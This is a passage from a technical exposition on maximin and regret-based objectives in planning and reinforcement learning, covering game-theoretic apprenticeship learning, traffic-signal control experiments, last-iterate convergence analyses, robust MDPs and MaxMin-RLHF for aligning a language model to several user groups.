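When β is close to 1, $\ln(1/\beta)$ is almost equal to $1-\beta$. Dividing by $(1-\beta)T$ then shows that the average weighted advantage is at most slightly above the average advantage on any one feature, including the worst. As in Chen and colleagues' proof, exact planning keeps the weighted advantage at or above the maximin value in every round, so the mixture's advantage on every feature is at most slightly below that value.

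Suppose that planning is exact, the features capture the true reward, and the demonstrations are long enough to make the effect of cutting them short negligible. Syed and Schapire's bound then implies that the mixture's expected reward is at least the expert's, plus the maximin value, minus ε, if

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{81\ln k}{2\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and there are enough demonstrations. The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the error per step. For three features and an error of 0.1 per step, the bound is about 4,450 rounds. With 300 features it rises only to about 23,100, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features. The demonstrations are also expensive: for three features and 95% confidence, the theorem asks for about 8,600 of them. These are worst-case figures, so a particular task may need far fewer.

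Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee by itself, since the average can't exceed the best, but which one depends on the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, which works if the designer can recognise good behaviour on sight.

The algorithm also requires a model of how actions lead from one situation to another. For cases where no model is available, Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates one from the demonstrations and treats any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents a later algorithm that learns the effects of actions while it acts. It repeats the same loop of weighting the rewards, planning and updating the weights, and its guarantee also applies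 to the average return over all the runs.

### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a simulator in which a car moves through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. The collision feature was 0 while the car was touching another car, the off-road feature was 0 while it was on the grass, and each was 1/2 otherwise. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

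| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

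Feature matching reproduced both experts' faults. The game-based apprentice improved on the bad expert in all three features, as the theory allows when the maximin value is positive.

The result with the fast expert needs a different explanation. The apprentice cannot exceed the expert's top speed, so an adversary can reduce its advantage to zero by putting all the weight on speed. The maximin value is therefore zero, and copying the expert, collisions included, would also have been a maximin solution. Since the objective does not favour one of these policies over the other, the improvement comes from the planning step. Multiplicative weights shrink but never reach zero, so in every round the planned policy gains something by avoiding collisions.

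The zero-point problem returns when there is no expert. On Syed and Schapire's scale, speed never scores below 1/2 and the other features never score above it, so a slow driver with no accidents has the same minimum as a medium-speed one. If speed had scored 0, 1/4 and 1/2 instead, the medium-speed driver's minimum would have been 1/4, and the maximin policy might have had some collisions in return for going faster. This change would have made no difference if an expert's score were being subtracted.

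Both experts were deliberately poor, so the experiment illustrates what the apprentice can do with a bad expert but gives little evidence about what it can do with a good one.

### Planning against a set of rewards

Without an expert, the problem is to plan when the reward could be any member of a known set. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider sets defined by a user's partial answers about what they want. For example, the user may have said that an action in a particular situation is worth between 2 and 5. If these constraints are all linear inequalities and the set is bounded, it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners.

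Planning the maximin policy for a polytope is a linear program. Instead of searching over policies directly, let $f(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. The expected reward is then $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)f(s,a)$, which is linear in *f*. The possible values of *f* are the non-negative ones that satisfy one linear equation for each situation $s'$:

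$$\sum_a f(s',a)=\alpha(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

Here $\alpha(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from *s* to $s'$ after action *a*. A planner can turn any such *f* back into a policy by choosing each action in a state with probability equal to its share of the visits to that state. The same conversion turns a mixture of policies into one randomised policy with the same expected rewards.

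A linear function over a polytope is lowest at a corner. So the planner can maximise a number *z*, subject to *z* being at most the expected reward at every corner. A set with separate bounds on 50 rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion, but there is no need to list them. If the set consists of all *r* with *Cr* ≤ *d*, the dual program gives

$$\min_{Cr\le d} r\cdot f\;=\;\max_{y\ge 0,\ C^{\top}y=-f}\ -d\cdot y.$$

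The planner can therefore maximise over *f* and *y* together in one linear program, whose size depends on the number of inequalities instead of the number of corners.

When the rewards have separate bounds, maximin is ordinary planning with every reward set to its lower bound. This is the worst case because visits are never negative. The upper bounds have no effect, so an action worth between 1 and 2 beats one worth between 0 and 3, and would still beat it if the 3 were raised to 300.

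### Why regret is harder to compute

Minimax regret takes the missed opportunity into account. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, compares the rules on these two actions. Maximin chooses the action worth between 1 and 2. Its largest regret is 2, because it could be worth 1 when the other action is worth 3. Choosing each action half the time reduces the largest regret to 1 but lowers the worst expected reward from 1 to 0.5.

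Like Syed and Schapire's objective, regret subtracts a baseline, but the baseline here is the best policy for each reward. The largest regret of a policy with visits *f* is

$$\max_{r,\,g}\ \big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big),$$

where the adversary picks both the reward *r* and a rival policy with visits *g*. The product $r\cdot g$ multiplies two unknowns, so this is no longer a linear program. The best rival's score is convex in the reward, and an uphill search on a convex function can stop at a corner that isn't the highest.

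Xu proves that when linear inequalities define the set of rewards, deciding whether a policy's largest regret is at least 1 is NP-complete, even if the effects of all actions are known. In the proof, an agent can take a sure reward of −1 or go on to *n* further choices. Each choice has two actions, whose unknown rewards lie between −1 and 0 and add up to −1. The sure option has a regret of 1 only if going on could earn 0, which requires one action in every pair to be worth 0 and the other −1. Each pair then encodes a yes-or-no decision, and further inequalities on the rewards can encode any linear constraints on those decisions. Finding decisions that satisfy such constraints is a standard NP-hard problem.

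Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, claim that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, and Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, repeat the claim. But the proof in Xu's thesis covers only computing the regret of a given policy. That is strong evidence that finding the minimax regret policy is also hard, but it doesn't by itself rule out an efficient method that finds the policy without computing its regret.

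Minimax regret is easy to compute when the set of rewards has few corners. Since regret is convex in the reward, its maximum lies at a corner. A planner can compute the best score at each corner in advance, then solve one linear program that minimises the largest shortfall. Syed and Schapire's set of weightings has only *k* corners, one for each feature, so minimax regret would be easy to compute there.

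Xu also gives a fast method for problems in which only a few policies are each best for at least one reward in the set. Regan and Boutilier later counted these policies in random problems with 64 situations, averaging over 20 problems for each number of independent reward values.

| Independent reward values | Policies that are best for some reward | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
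| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The extra computation can be worthwhile if a user is available to answer questions. In their 2009 experiments, Regan and Boutilier simulated users who said whether a reward was above some threshold. They asked about the uncertain rewards that mattered most to the current policy or to the adversary's rival policy. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while about two thirds of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained.

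Planning by maximin between questions produced policies much further from optimal under the true reward than the regret-based procedure did. Except in the early stages, the regret-based procedure also achieved higher worst-case rewards, because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty. In a computing problem with 900 combinations of situation and action, it asked about 12% of them, compared with 68% for the maximin version. The simulated users always answered correctly, so the results do not show how well either procedure would work with people who make mistakes about what they want.

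## Reinforcement learning for the worst-served objective

Planning by linear programming requires a model of how actions lead from one situation to the next. Engineers who want a traffic light to adapt to its junction usually lack such a model, so the controller must learn from experience. Park and colleagues use traffic-light control to test whether a learner can find a maximin policy by trial and error.

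In the simulation, four roads meet at a junction. Every 30 seconds the controller chooses one of four light settings, such as letting cars from the north and south go straight on. Its input is the current setting and the number of moving and stationary cars in each lane. Each road has its own reward, proportional to minus the total waiting time of its cars, so −1,000 is better than −2,000. Four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west.

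### Why the minimum has no Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation. For a single reward, it defines the value of situation *s* as

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

When the objective is a single long-run reward, the best action in a situation depends only on the action's immediate reward and the situations it can lead to, not on the rest of the policy. This stops being true when the objective is the minimum of several long-run rewards.

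Suppose a junction of two roads has one of two traffic patterns each morning, with equal probability. The table shows how many minutes each plan saves a driver on road 1 and on road 2.

| Pattern | Favour one road | Share the green light |
|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Y | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |

For pattern X alone, maximin selects sharing, because any chance of favouring road 1 lowers road 2's average saving below one minute. It selects sharing for pattern Y too, so a controller that solves each pattern separately saves each road one minute. But favouring one road under each pattern saves each road four minutes half the time, an average of two. The best plan for X therefore depends on what the controller would do on a morning with pattern Y, and the Bellman equation does not include that information.

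### Counting visits

The way round this is to describe the whole policy at once by its visit frequencies *f*(*s*, *a*), as planners do when a reward is uncertain. Every long-run reward is linear in *f*, so the maximin problem becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{f\ge 0,\;z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}r_k(s,a)f(s,a)\ge z\ \text{ for every } k,$$

$$\sum_a f(s',a)=\alpha(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)f(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

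Here *z* is the guaranteed level and α(*s*′) is the probability of starting in *s*′. The program still requires the transition probabilities *p*, but its dual is easier to learn from experience.

To derive the dual, attach a multiplier $w_k\ge 0$ to each reward constraint and a multiplier *v*(*s*) to each visit equation, and add the results to *z*. Collecting terms gives

$$z\Big(1-\sum_k w_k\Big)+\sum_s\alpha(s)v(s)+\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')-v(s)\Big].$$

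If *f* and *z* satisfy the constraints, the added terms are zero or positive, so this expression is at least *z*. Its maximum over all *z* and all non-negative *f* is therefore an upper bound on the maximin value. The maximum is infinite unless the multipliers $w_k$ sum to one and the square bracket is never positive. When both conditions hold, the maximum equals $\sum_s\alpha(s)v(s)$. The dual program minimises this bound, and for linear programs the minimum equals the maximin value.

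The condition on the square bracket says that *v*(*s*) is at least the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the single reward $\sum_k w_kr_k$. For fixed weights, the smallest *v* that satisfies it is the ordinary value function for that reward. The dual problem is therefore

$$\min_w L(w),\qquad L(w)=\max_\pi\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi).$$

The Bellman equation is usable again, inside a search over one weight per reward.

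The function *L* is convex because each policy's weighted value is linear in the weights. With two rewards, each policy gives a straight line, and *L* follows the highest line at each point. Take the midpoint between two weightings. The policy that is best at the midpoint scores the average of its scores at the two ends, and neither of those scores can exceed *L* at that end. So *L* at the midpoint is at most the average of *L* at the ends.

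In the junction example, with weight *w* on road 1,

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\max(4w,1)+\tfrac12\max(4(1-w),1).$$

This falls from 2.5 at *w* = 0 to 2 at *w* = 1/4, stays at 2 until *w* = 3/4 and then rises again. The lowest value, 2, is the maximin value. For any *w* strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, the only best response is to favour one road under each pattern, which is the maximin policy. In other problems, such as the one with the three actions A, B and C, the lowest point is a corner, and the weights there don't determine the policy. Park and colleagues add an entropy bonus for this reason.

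### Learning the weights

For fixed weights, Park and colleagues use soft Q-learning, a standard method for a single reward with an entropy bonus. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total weighted reward and bonus that the controller can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Whenever the controller moves from *s* to *s*′, training shifts this estimate towards

$$\sum_k w_kr_k(s,a)+\gamma\beta\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')/\beta},$$

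where β is the strength of the bonus. When β is small, the logarithmic term is close to the highest *Q* available in *s*′, as in the Bellman equation. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. The method needs no model because the moves that the controller observes take the place of the transition probabilities.

The weights are harder to update. With the bonus, the slope of *L* with respect to $w_k$ equals the long-run value of reward *k* under the best response, but the network learns only the weighted total. Park and colleagues therefore estimate the slope by trying out nearby weights:

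1. Make 20 copies of the network and give each one slightly different weights, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Train every copy for one step on the same batch of past experience, and calculate its predicted total from the start of a run.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these totals from the weights. Its coefficients estimate the slope.
4. Discard the copies and move the weights a small step downhill. If they are no longer non-negative with a sum of one, replace them with the nearest list that is.
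5. Train the main network with the new weights, collect more experience and repeat.

They prove that with enough copies the regression recovers the slope of a slightly smoothed version of *L*. The proof assumes that each copy supplies the exact value of *L* for its weights. In practice each copy has had only one training step with those weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

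The copies added about 8% to the running time in the traffic simulation. In a simpler simulation of two animal species, they made training about five times slower.

### Three experiments

Park and colleagues compare their method with two other learners. The first maximises the average of the rewards. The second keeps a separate value estimate for each reward and takes the minimum inside its update, choosing the next action by $\max_{a'}\min_k\,[r_k+\gamma Q_k(s',a')]$. Its objective is the expected value of the lowest reward, which can be well below the lowest expected reward.

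| Task | What the numbers measure | Learned weights | Average objective | Minimum inside the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | Objects of types 1 and 2 | (0.96, 2.88) | (0.76, 2.56) | (0.64, 0.60) |
| Species Conservation | Sea otters and their prey | (27, 38) | (4, 87) | (22, 29) |
| Traffic | Return of the worst road | −1,455 | −2,397 | −1,837 |

The best possible result in the Four-Room maze is (1, 3). That result is optimal for all three objectives, so the differences in the first row reflect how well each method learned and are not evidence for maximin as an objective. The learner that takes the minimum inside its update did badly because its estimates started near zero. The minimum stays at zero until a run collects both types of object, which rarely happens early in training.

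The objectives do conflict in Species Conservation, where the learner manages populations of endangered sea otters and their prey. Optimising the average produces a larger total but almost eliminates the otters. Maximin lowers that total by more than a quarter but keeps 27 otters instead of 4.

In the traffic simulation, maximising the average return across the four roads left long waits on the busy ones. The standard deviation of the roads' returns was 937 under this objective and 175 with learned weights, which averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues ran their method with the weights fixed at 1/4 each, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened again. This test is more informative than the comparison with other learners because only the weights differ.

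The weights are less informative about the roads themselves. North and south receive the same amount of traffic, so the difference between their weights, 0.43 and 0.30, may come from training.

The figure of −1,455 also somewhat overstates how well the worst-served road does. Park and colleagues trained five controllers, averaged each road's return over all five and then took the minimum. Suppose one controller gives two roads returns of −1,000 and −2,000, and another gives them −2,000 and −1,000. Averaging first gives a minimum of −1,500, although each controller leaves one road at −2,000. In a later paper from largely the same group, Byeon and colleagues take the minimum for each controller before averaging, which lowers the figure to −1,681. The second measure is more relevant because a city would install only one controller.

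### Why the last policy can keep moving

Multiplicative weights can make a planner alternate for ever between lopsided policies, even though their average is good. Byeon and colleagues say their group's earlier method has the same limitation, because its guarantee covers only an average over training. But a developer normally keeps the last network. For that network to be good on its own, the updates must settle down, which mathematicians call last-iterate convergence.

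A small game shows why they may not. The learner picks a number *x* to raise the product *xy*, and the adversary picks *y* to lower it. The saddle point is (0, 0). Suppose both players repeatedly move in their preferred direction by 0.1 times the slope, so that *x* becomes *x* + 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* − 0.1*x*. The squared distance from the saddle point is then

$$(x+0.1y)^2+(y-0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2),$$

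so it grows by 1% per step and the players spiral outwards.

If the learner is penalised by 0.05*x*² and the adversary by 0.05*y*², the updates become 0.99*x* + 0.1*y* and 0.99*y* − 0.1*x*, and the squared distance to the saddle point shrinks by about 1% per step. These penalties don't move the saddle point in this game, but in most games they do.

Byeon and colleagues add charges of this kind to the maximin game. Their payoff is

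$$\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)+\beta\,H(\pi)-\tau\,H(w),\qquad H(w)=-\sum_k w_k\log w_k,$$

where *H*(π) is the discounted total entropy of the policy. The adversary wants a low payoff and *H*(*w*) is highest for equal weights, so the last term rewards the adversary for spreading its weight.

They find the saddle point by mirror descent. In each round, a player improves a linear approximation of its payoff and pays for moving away from its previous choice, with the distance measured by KL divergence. The adversary's update has a simple formula, which one can write as

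$$w_k^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ \big(w_k\,e^{-\lambda J_k(\pi)}\big)^{1/(1+\lambda\tau)},$$

where λ is the step size. The expression in brackets is the usual multiplicative-weights rule. The exponent is below 1, so it pulls the weights towards equality. With an exponent of 0.67, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.19 if the two rewards are equal.

The policy changes gradually too. In small problems its new probabilities are proportional to

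$$\pi(a\mid s)^{q}\,e^{(1-q)Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

where *q* is slightly below 1 and *Q* is the current policy's weighted action value. For neural networks, Byeon and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that limits how far each update moves the policy.

The newer method's network estimates each road's value separately, so the adversary can find the gradient without copies of the network. With four rewards, the traffic controller has 13,704 parameters, compared with 274,084 for the earlier method, which uses 20 copies. Training takes 111 minutes instead of 346.

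### What the convergence theorem covers

Byeon and colleagues prove that the policy, the weights and the values all converge to the saddle point of their modified game from any starting point. The theorem applies to finite numbers of situations and actions, and at first assumes that the learner can evaluate each policy exactly. After *t* rounds the error is at most a constant times

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big)^t,$$

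where ε is a small number that sets both step sizes. The policy's step is proportional to ε and the weights' step roughly to ε², so the weights change more slowly than the policy.

The number of rounds needed therefore grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\text{error})$. At ε = 0.01, reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes about 46,000 rounds. If the learner has to estimate values from samples, the bound on the number of samples for each pair of situation and action grows, apart from logarithms, like

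$$\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^6\,\text{error}^2}.$$

With two rewards, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and a target error of 0.1, this expression is about 10¹⁸. The bound shows that the method works in principle but gives little indication of how long training takes.

There is a more serious problem with the size of τ. For a fixed policy, the adversary's charge replaces the minimum with

$$-\tau\log\sum_k e^{-J_k/\tau},$$

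which lies between the lowest reward and τ log *K* below it. A small τ therefore keeps the game close to maximin. But the theorem requires

$$\tau\ \ge\ \frac{12K\,(r_{\max}+\beta\log|A|)^2}{\beta\,(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward and |*A*| is the number of actions. In the smallest test problems of Byeon and colleagues, rewards go up to 20, γ is 0.95, β is 0.05, and there are two rewards and two actions. The theorem then needs a τ of about 30 billion. They used 0.05.

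The difference matters because the adversary's weights at the saddle point are proportional to $e^{-J_k/\tau}$. Long-run rewards in these problems cannot exceed 400, so with τ at 30 billion the weights are equal to at least seven decimal places, and the solution is practically that of the average objective. Whatever the rewards, the required τ is so large compared with the possible differences between long-run rewards that no weight can be more than about 3% larger than another. The theorem therefore proves last-iterate convergence only for games in which the adversary weights the rewards almost equally.

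The evidence for small values of τ is therefore experimental. With τ at 0.05, Byeon and colleagues tested their method on 50 random problems in each of three sizes, with up to four situations, four actions and six rewards. The average gap from a saddle point of the original game fell quickly. In three further examples, their method settled close to the optimum while the earlier method kept oscillating.

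### Results in traffic

The table shows the worst return for each controller, averaged over five training runs. The first scenario is the original one with four roads. The second has a different traffic flow, and the third uses that flow with a separate reward for each of 16 lanes.

| Method | Original, 4 roads | Uneven, 4 roads | Uneven, 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised game, adaptive version | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
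| Regularised game, basic version | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Learned weights with 20 copies | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| All weight on the currently lowest reward | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Minimum inside the update | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average objective | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The fairest comparison for the basic version is with the fourth row. Both methods train the policy with PPO, but the fourth-row method puts all the weight on whichever reward is lowest in the latest batch of experience. The basic version spreads the weight and changes it gradually, and its worst return is 20% to 22% higher in all three scenarios. Some of this gain may be due to tuning, since Byeon and colleagues searched 63 combinations of settings for the adversary in each scenario. They don't report how much these returns vary across training runs.

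The adaptive version pulls the weights towards a changing target instead of towards equality. If reward *j* is currently the lowest, the target for reward *i* is proportional to $e^{\mathbb{E}[r_ir_j]}$. Both rewards are negative waiting times, so their product is large when long waits on the two roads coincide. The adversary therefore also gives weight to roads that tend to be congested at the same time as the worst one.

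This improves on the basic version by 16%, 1% and 13% in the three scenarios, but it has no convergence proof. The target also depends on the zero point of the rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes the products unevenly. The basic update avoids this because the constant cancels out when the weights are rescaled.

On tasks other than traffic, the gains over the earlier method varied. In a version of Four-Room with more objects, the lowest return rose from 1.02 to 1.56 with the basic version and 1.80 with the adaptive one. In a task with a robot arm and four targets, it rose only from 23.54 to 25.13 and 25.27, respectively. In Species Conservation, it stayed at 27 with the basic version and rose to 31 with the adaptive one. Byeon and colleagues say that maximin works best when the rewards have the same units. Their traffic rewards do, since all of them measure waiting time.

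### Prediction instead of a charge

Another way to stop the spiral is to let each player anticipate the other's next move. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In each round, the policy and the adversary first make provisional updates based on the previous round's provisional choices. Each then returns to where it started the round and makes its actual update in response to the other's provisional choice. In the game with payoff *xy* and a step size of 0.1, this kind of prediction shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1% per round, without any added penalty.

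Their objective maximises a weighted sum of some rewards, such as helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while other rewards, such as safety, only have to reach a minimum that the developer sets. Each minimum has a multiplier that rises while the policy falls short of it and drops when the policy exceeds it. The multipliers don't have to sum to one, and all of them can be zero if the policy comfortably meets every constraint. Unlike maximin, which raises the lowest reward as far as possible, this objective puts no further weight on a constrained reward once it is high enough. It resembles the principle that most of the student groups chose behind the veil of ignorance, which was to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum.

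Li and colleagues point out that the KL penalty helps only on the policy's side. The payoff is still linear in the multipliers, so ordinary updates may fail to converge. One alternative is to train the policy almost to its optimum after every change in the multipliers, which takes a lot of computation. Another is to use the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but a neural network may be unable to match that policy.

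With predictive updates, the last policy provably converges to the constrained optimum when the learner can choose any probabilities for the responses. This holds if some policy exceeds every required minimum, rewards are bounded and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. For neural networks, the last policy is guaranteed only to come within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent.

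Unlike the theorem for the regularised game, this result involves no penalty on the adversary, so convergence doesn't require nearly equal weights. But it applies to fixed constraints, and doesn't by itself show that the last policy converges when the objective is the minimum of several rewards.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

In all these problems the adversary chooses how much each reward counts. Planning usually becomes harder if the adversary chooses the transition probabilities instead, because long-run rewards are linear in the reward weights but depend on products of transition probabilities over successive steps.

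Suppose a traffic-light controller receives a reward of 1 if a bus arrives during the first light setting and none arrives during the second. The probability of a bus, *q*, is the same both times, but is known only to be between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected reward is *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at the two ends of the range, where it equals 0.21. The adversary is therefore minimising a concave curve, and a downhill search on such a curve can stop at one end even when the other is lower. When many situations share several unknown quantities, there can be too many separate low points to check.

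Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), avoid this difficulty by assuming that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each situation and action independently. This assumption is known as rectangularity. If *P*(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action *a* in situation *s*, there is again a Bellman equation:

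$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

Epstein and Schneider restored consistency over time with the same kind of restriction, and it has a similar drawback here. An adversary that chooses each probability separately can set the probability of a bus to 0.3 for the first light setting and 0.7 for the second. This lowers the guarantee from 0.21 to 0.09, even though the controller knows the two probabilities are equal.

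Maximin over several rewards needs no such assumption, because the linear program can use the same weights in every situation. Allowing different weights in each situation would make the solution worse. In the example of the two traffic patterns, the adversary could put all its weight on road 2 under pattern X and on road 1 under pattern Y. The controller would then share the green light every morning and save each road one minute instead of two.

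## MaxMin-RLHF, one language model for several groups

A developer who wants a language model to serve several groups of users can't measure each group's reward directly and has to learn it from the members' comparisons of responses. Ordinary RLHF uses the comparisons from all groups to train one reward model. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains one language model to improve the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst.

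### What one reward model learns

Suppose every annotator compares a short reply with a long one. Group 1 scores the short reply at 1 and the long one at −1, and group 2 does the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, group 1 chooses the short reply 88% of the time and group 2 chooses it 12% of the time. If group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons, the short reply wins about 73% of the total (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12). A reward model trained on all the comparisons scores the short reply about 1 point above the long one, although the true difference is 2 for group 1 and −2 for group 2. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, with enough data, a single reward model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons.

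Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging rewards. Suppose group 1 prefers the short reply by 1 point, while group 2 prefers the long one by 10. The short reply still wins 58% of the comparisons, so the reward model favours it. But the average reward favours the long reply, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. A probability cannot exceed one, so a very strong preference affects the reward model only a little more than a fairly strong one. Ordinary RLHF can therefore fail to maximise the average reward, as well as the reward of the worst-off group.

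### The "impossibility" bound

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm to a group by its alignment gap. This is the score that the group would get from a model trained only on its own reward, minus the score it gets from the actual model. Both scores are expected rewards minus the KL penalty. Their theorem states that training on a single reward model leaves group *u* with a gap of at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

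The terms have the following meanings:

- $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons.
- ε measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of group *u* and some other group *j*, minus the largest distance between *j* and any group except *u*. With two groups, it is the distance between them, which is 0.76 in the example.
- *D* limits the size of the features from which the reward models calculate their scores, and λ is small if some combination of those features hardly varies.
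- *L* is one divided by the lowest probability that the policies give to any response, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

The bound is larger for small and unusual groups, but reducing a group's share from a half to almost nothing only doubles it. *L* is at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is so large for a language model that the guaranteed gap is practically zero.

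The proof also has errors. One step fails to square ε(1 − η<sub>u</sub>), which is below 1, so correcting it weakens the bound. Another step omits the constants that make a policy's probabilities sum to one. Without them, the proof treats rewards that differ only by a constant as different, even though they produce the same policy and a gap of zero.

There is a simpler way to see what the gap measures. The formula for the KL-regularised solution gives its exact value,

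$$\text{gap}_u=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the model tailored to group *u*. The gap is zero only if the actual model is the tailored one. So if two groups' tailored models differ, no single model can have a zero gap for both, however a developer trains it. The table shows the gaps in the example with scores of 1 and −1, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| Training | Chance of the short reply | Gap for group 1 | Gap for group 2 |
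|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 80% of data from group 1 | 73% | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| One reward model, equal shares | 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The max-min model also has a gap, so the theorem is not an argument for max-min training in particular. Here, max-min training divides the loss equally between the two groups. If 80% of users belong to group 1, it also raises the average gap per user from 0.27 to 0.43. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether one accepts the egalitarian principle, which the theorem does not support or undermine. In this symmetrical case, a developer could get the same policy from ordinary RLHF by giving the two groups' comparisons equal weight.

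### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

Annotators rarely come with labels that say which group they belong to. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and updating a model of each group. The whole procedure is:

1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
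2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models stop changing.
4. Estimate the language model's expected reward under each reward model, and select the group with the lowest.
5. Update the language model with PPO to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. Return to step 4.

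For example, suppose an annotator has made ten comparisons. One reward model gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 0.7, and another gives each a probability of 0.5. The ten choices together are about 29 times as probable under the first model, so the method assigns the annotator to that model's group. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

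The number of groups matters because maximin ignores their size. If there are too few, a minority may end up in a larger group whose reward model averages out its preferences. If there are too many, a few annotators with unusual preferences may form their own group and receive as much protection as a much larger one.

Step 4 puts all the weight on one group at a time. In Byeon and colleagues' traffic experiments, a controller trained this way did worse than one whose weights changed gradually. Chakraborty and colleagues keep the last policy and do not prove that it ends up close to the maximin solution.

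### The experiments of 2024

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, then five years old, to write film reviews. The majority group accounted for 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, while the minority group accounted for 20% and preferred short ones. An automatic sentiment classifier determined the majority's preferences, and a length count determined the minority's. After ordinary RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. Max-min training made them both positive and short.

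This was an easy test because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted and a review can be both positive and short. *MPO* describes a similar experiment with the newer LLaMA 3.2-3B, in which the single reward model neglected sentiment instead of length.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. GPT-4 was told, for example, to prefer answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted these two groups' choices as the second group's share of users shrank.

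| Ratio of users | Majority (school-level) | Minority (PhD-level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

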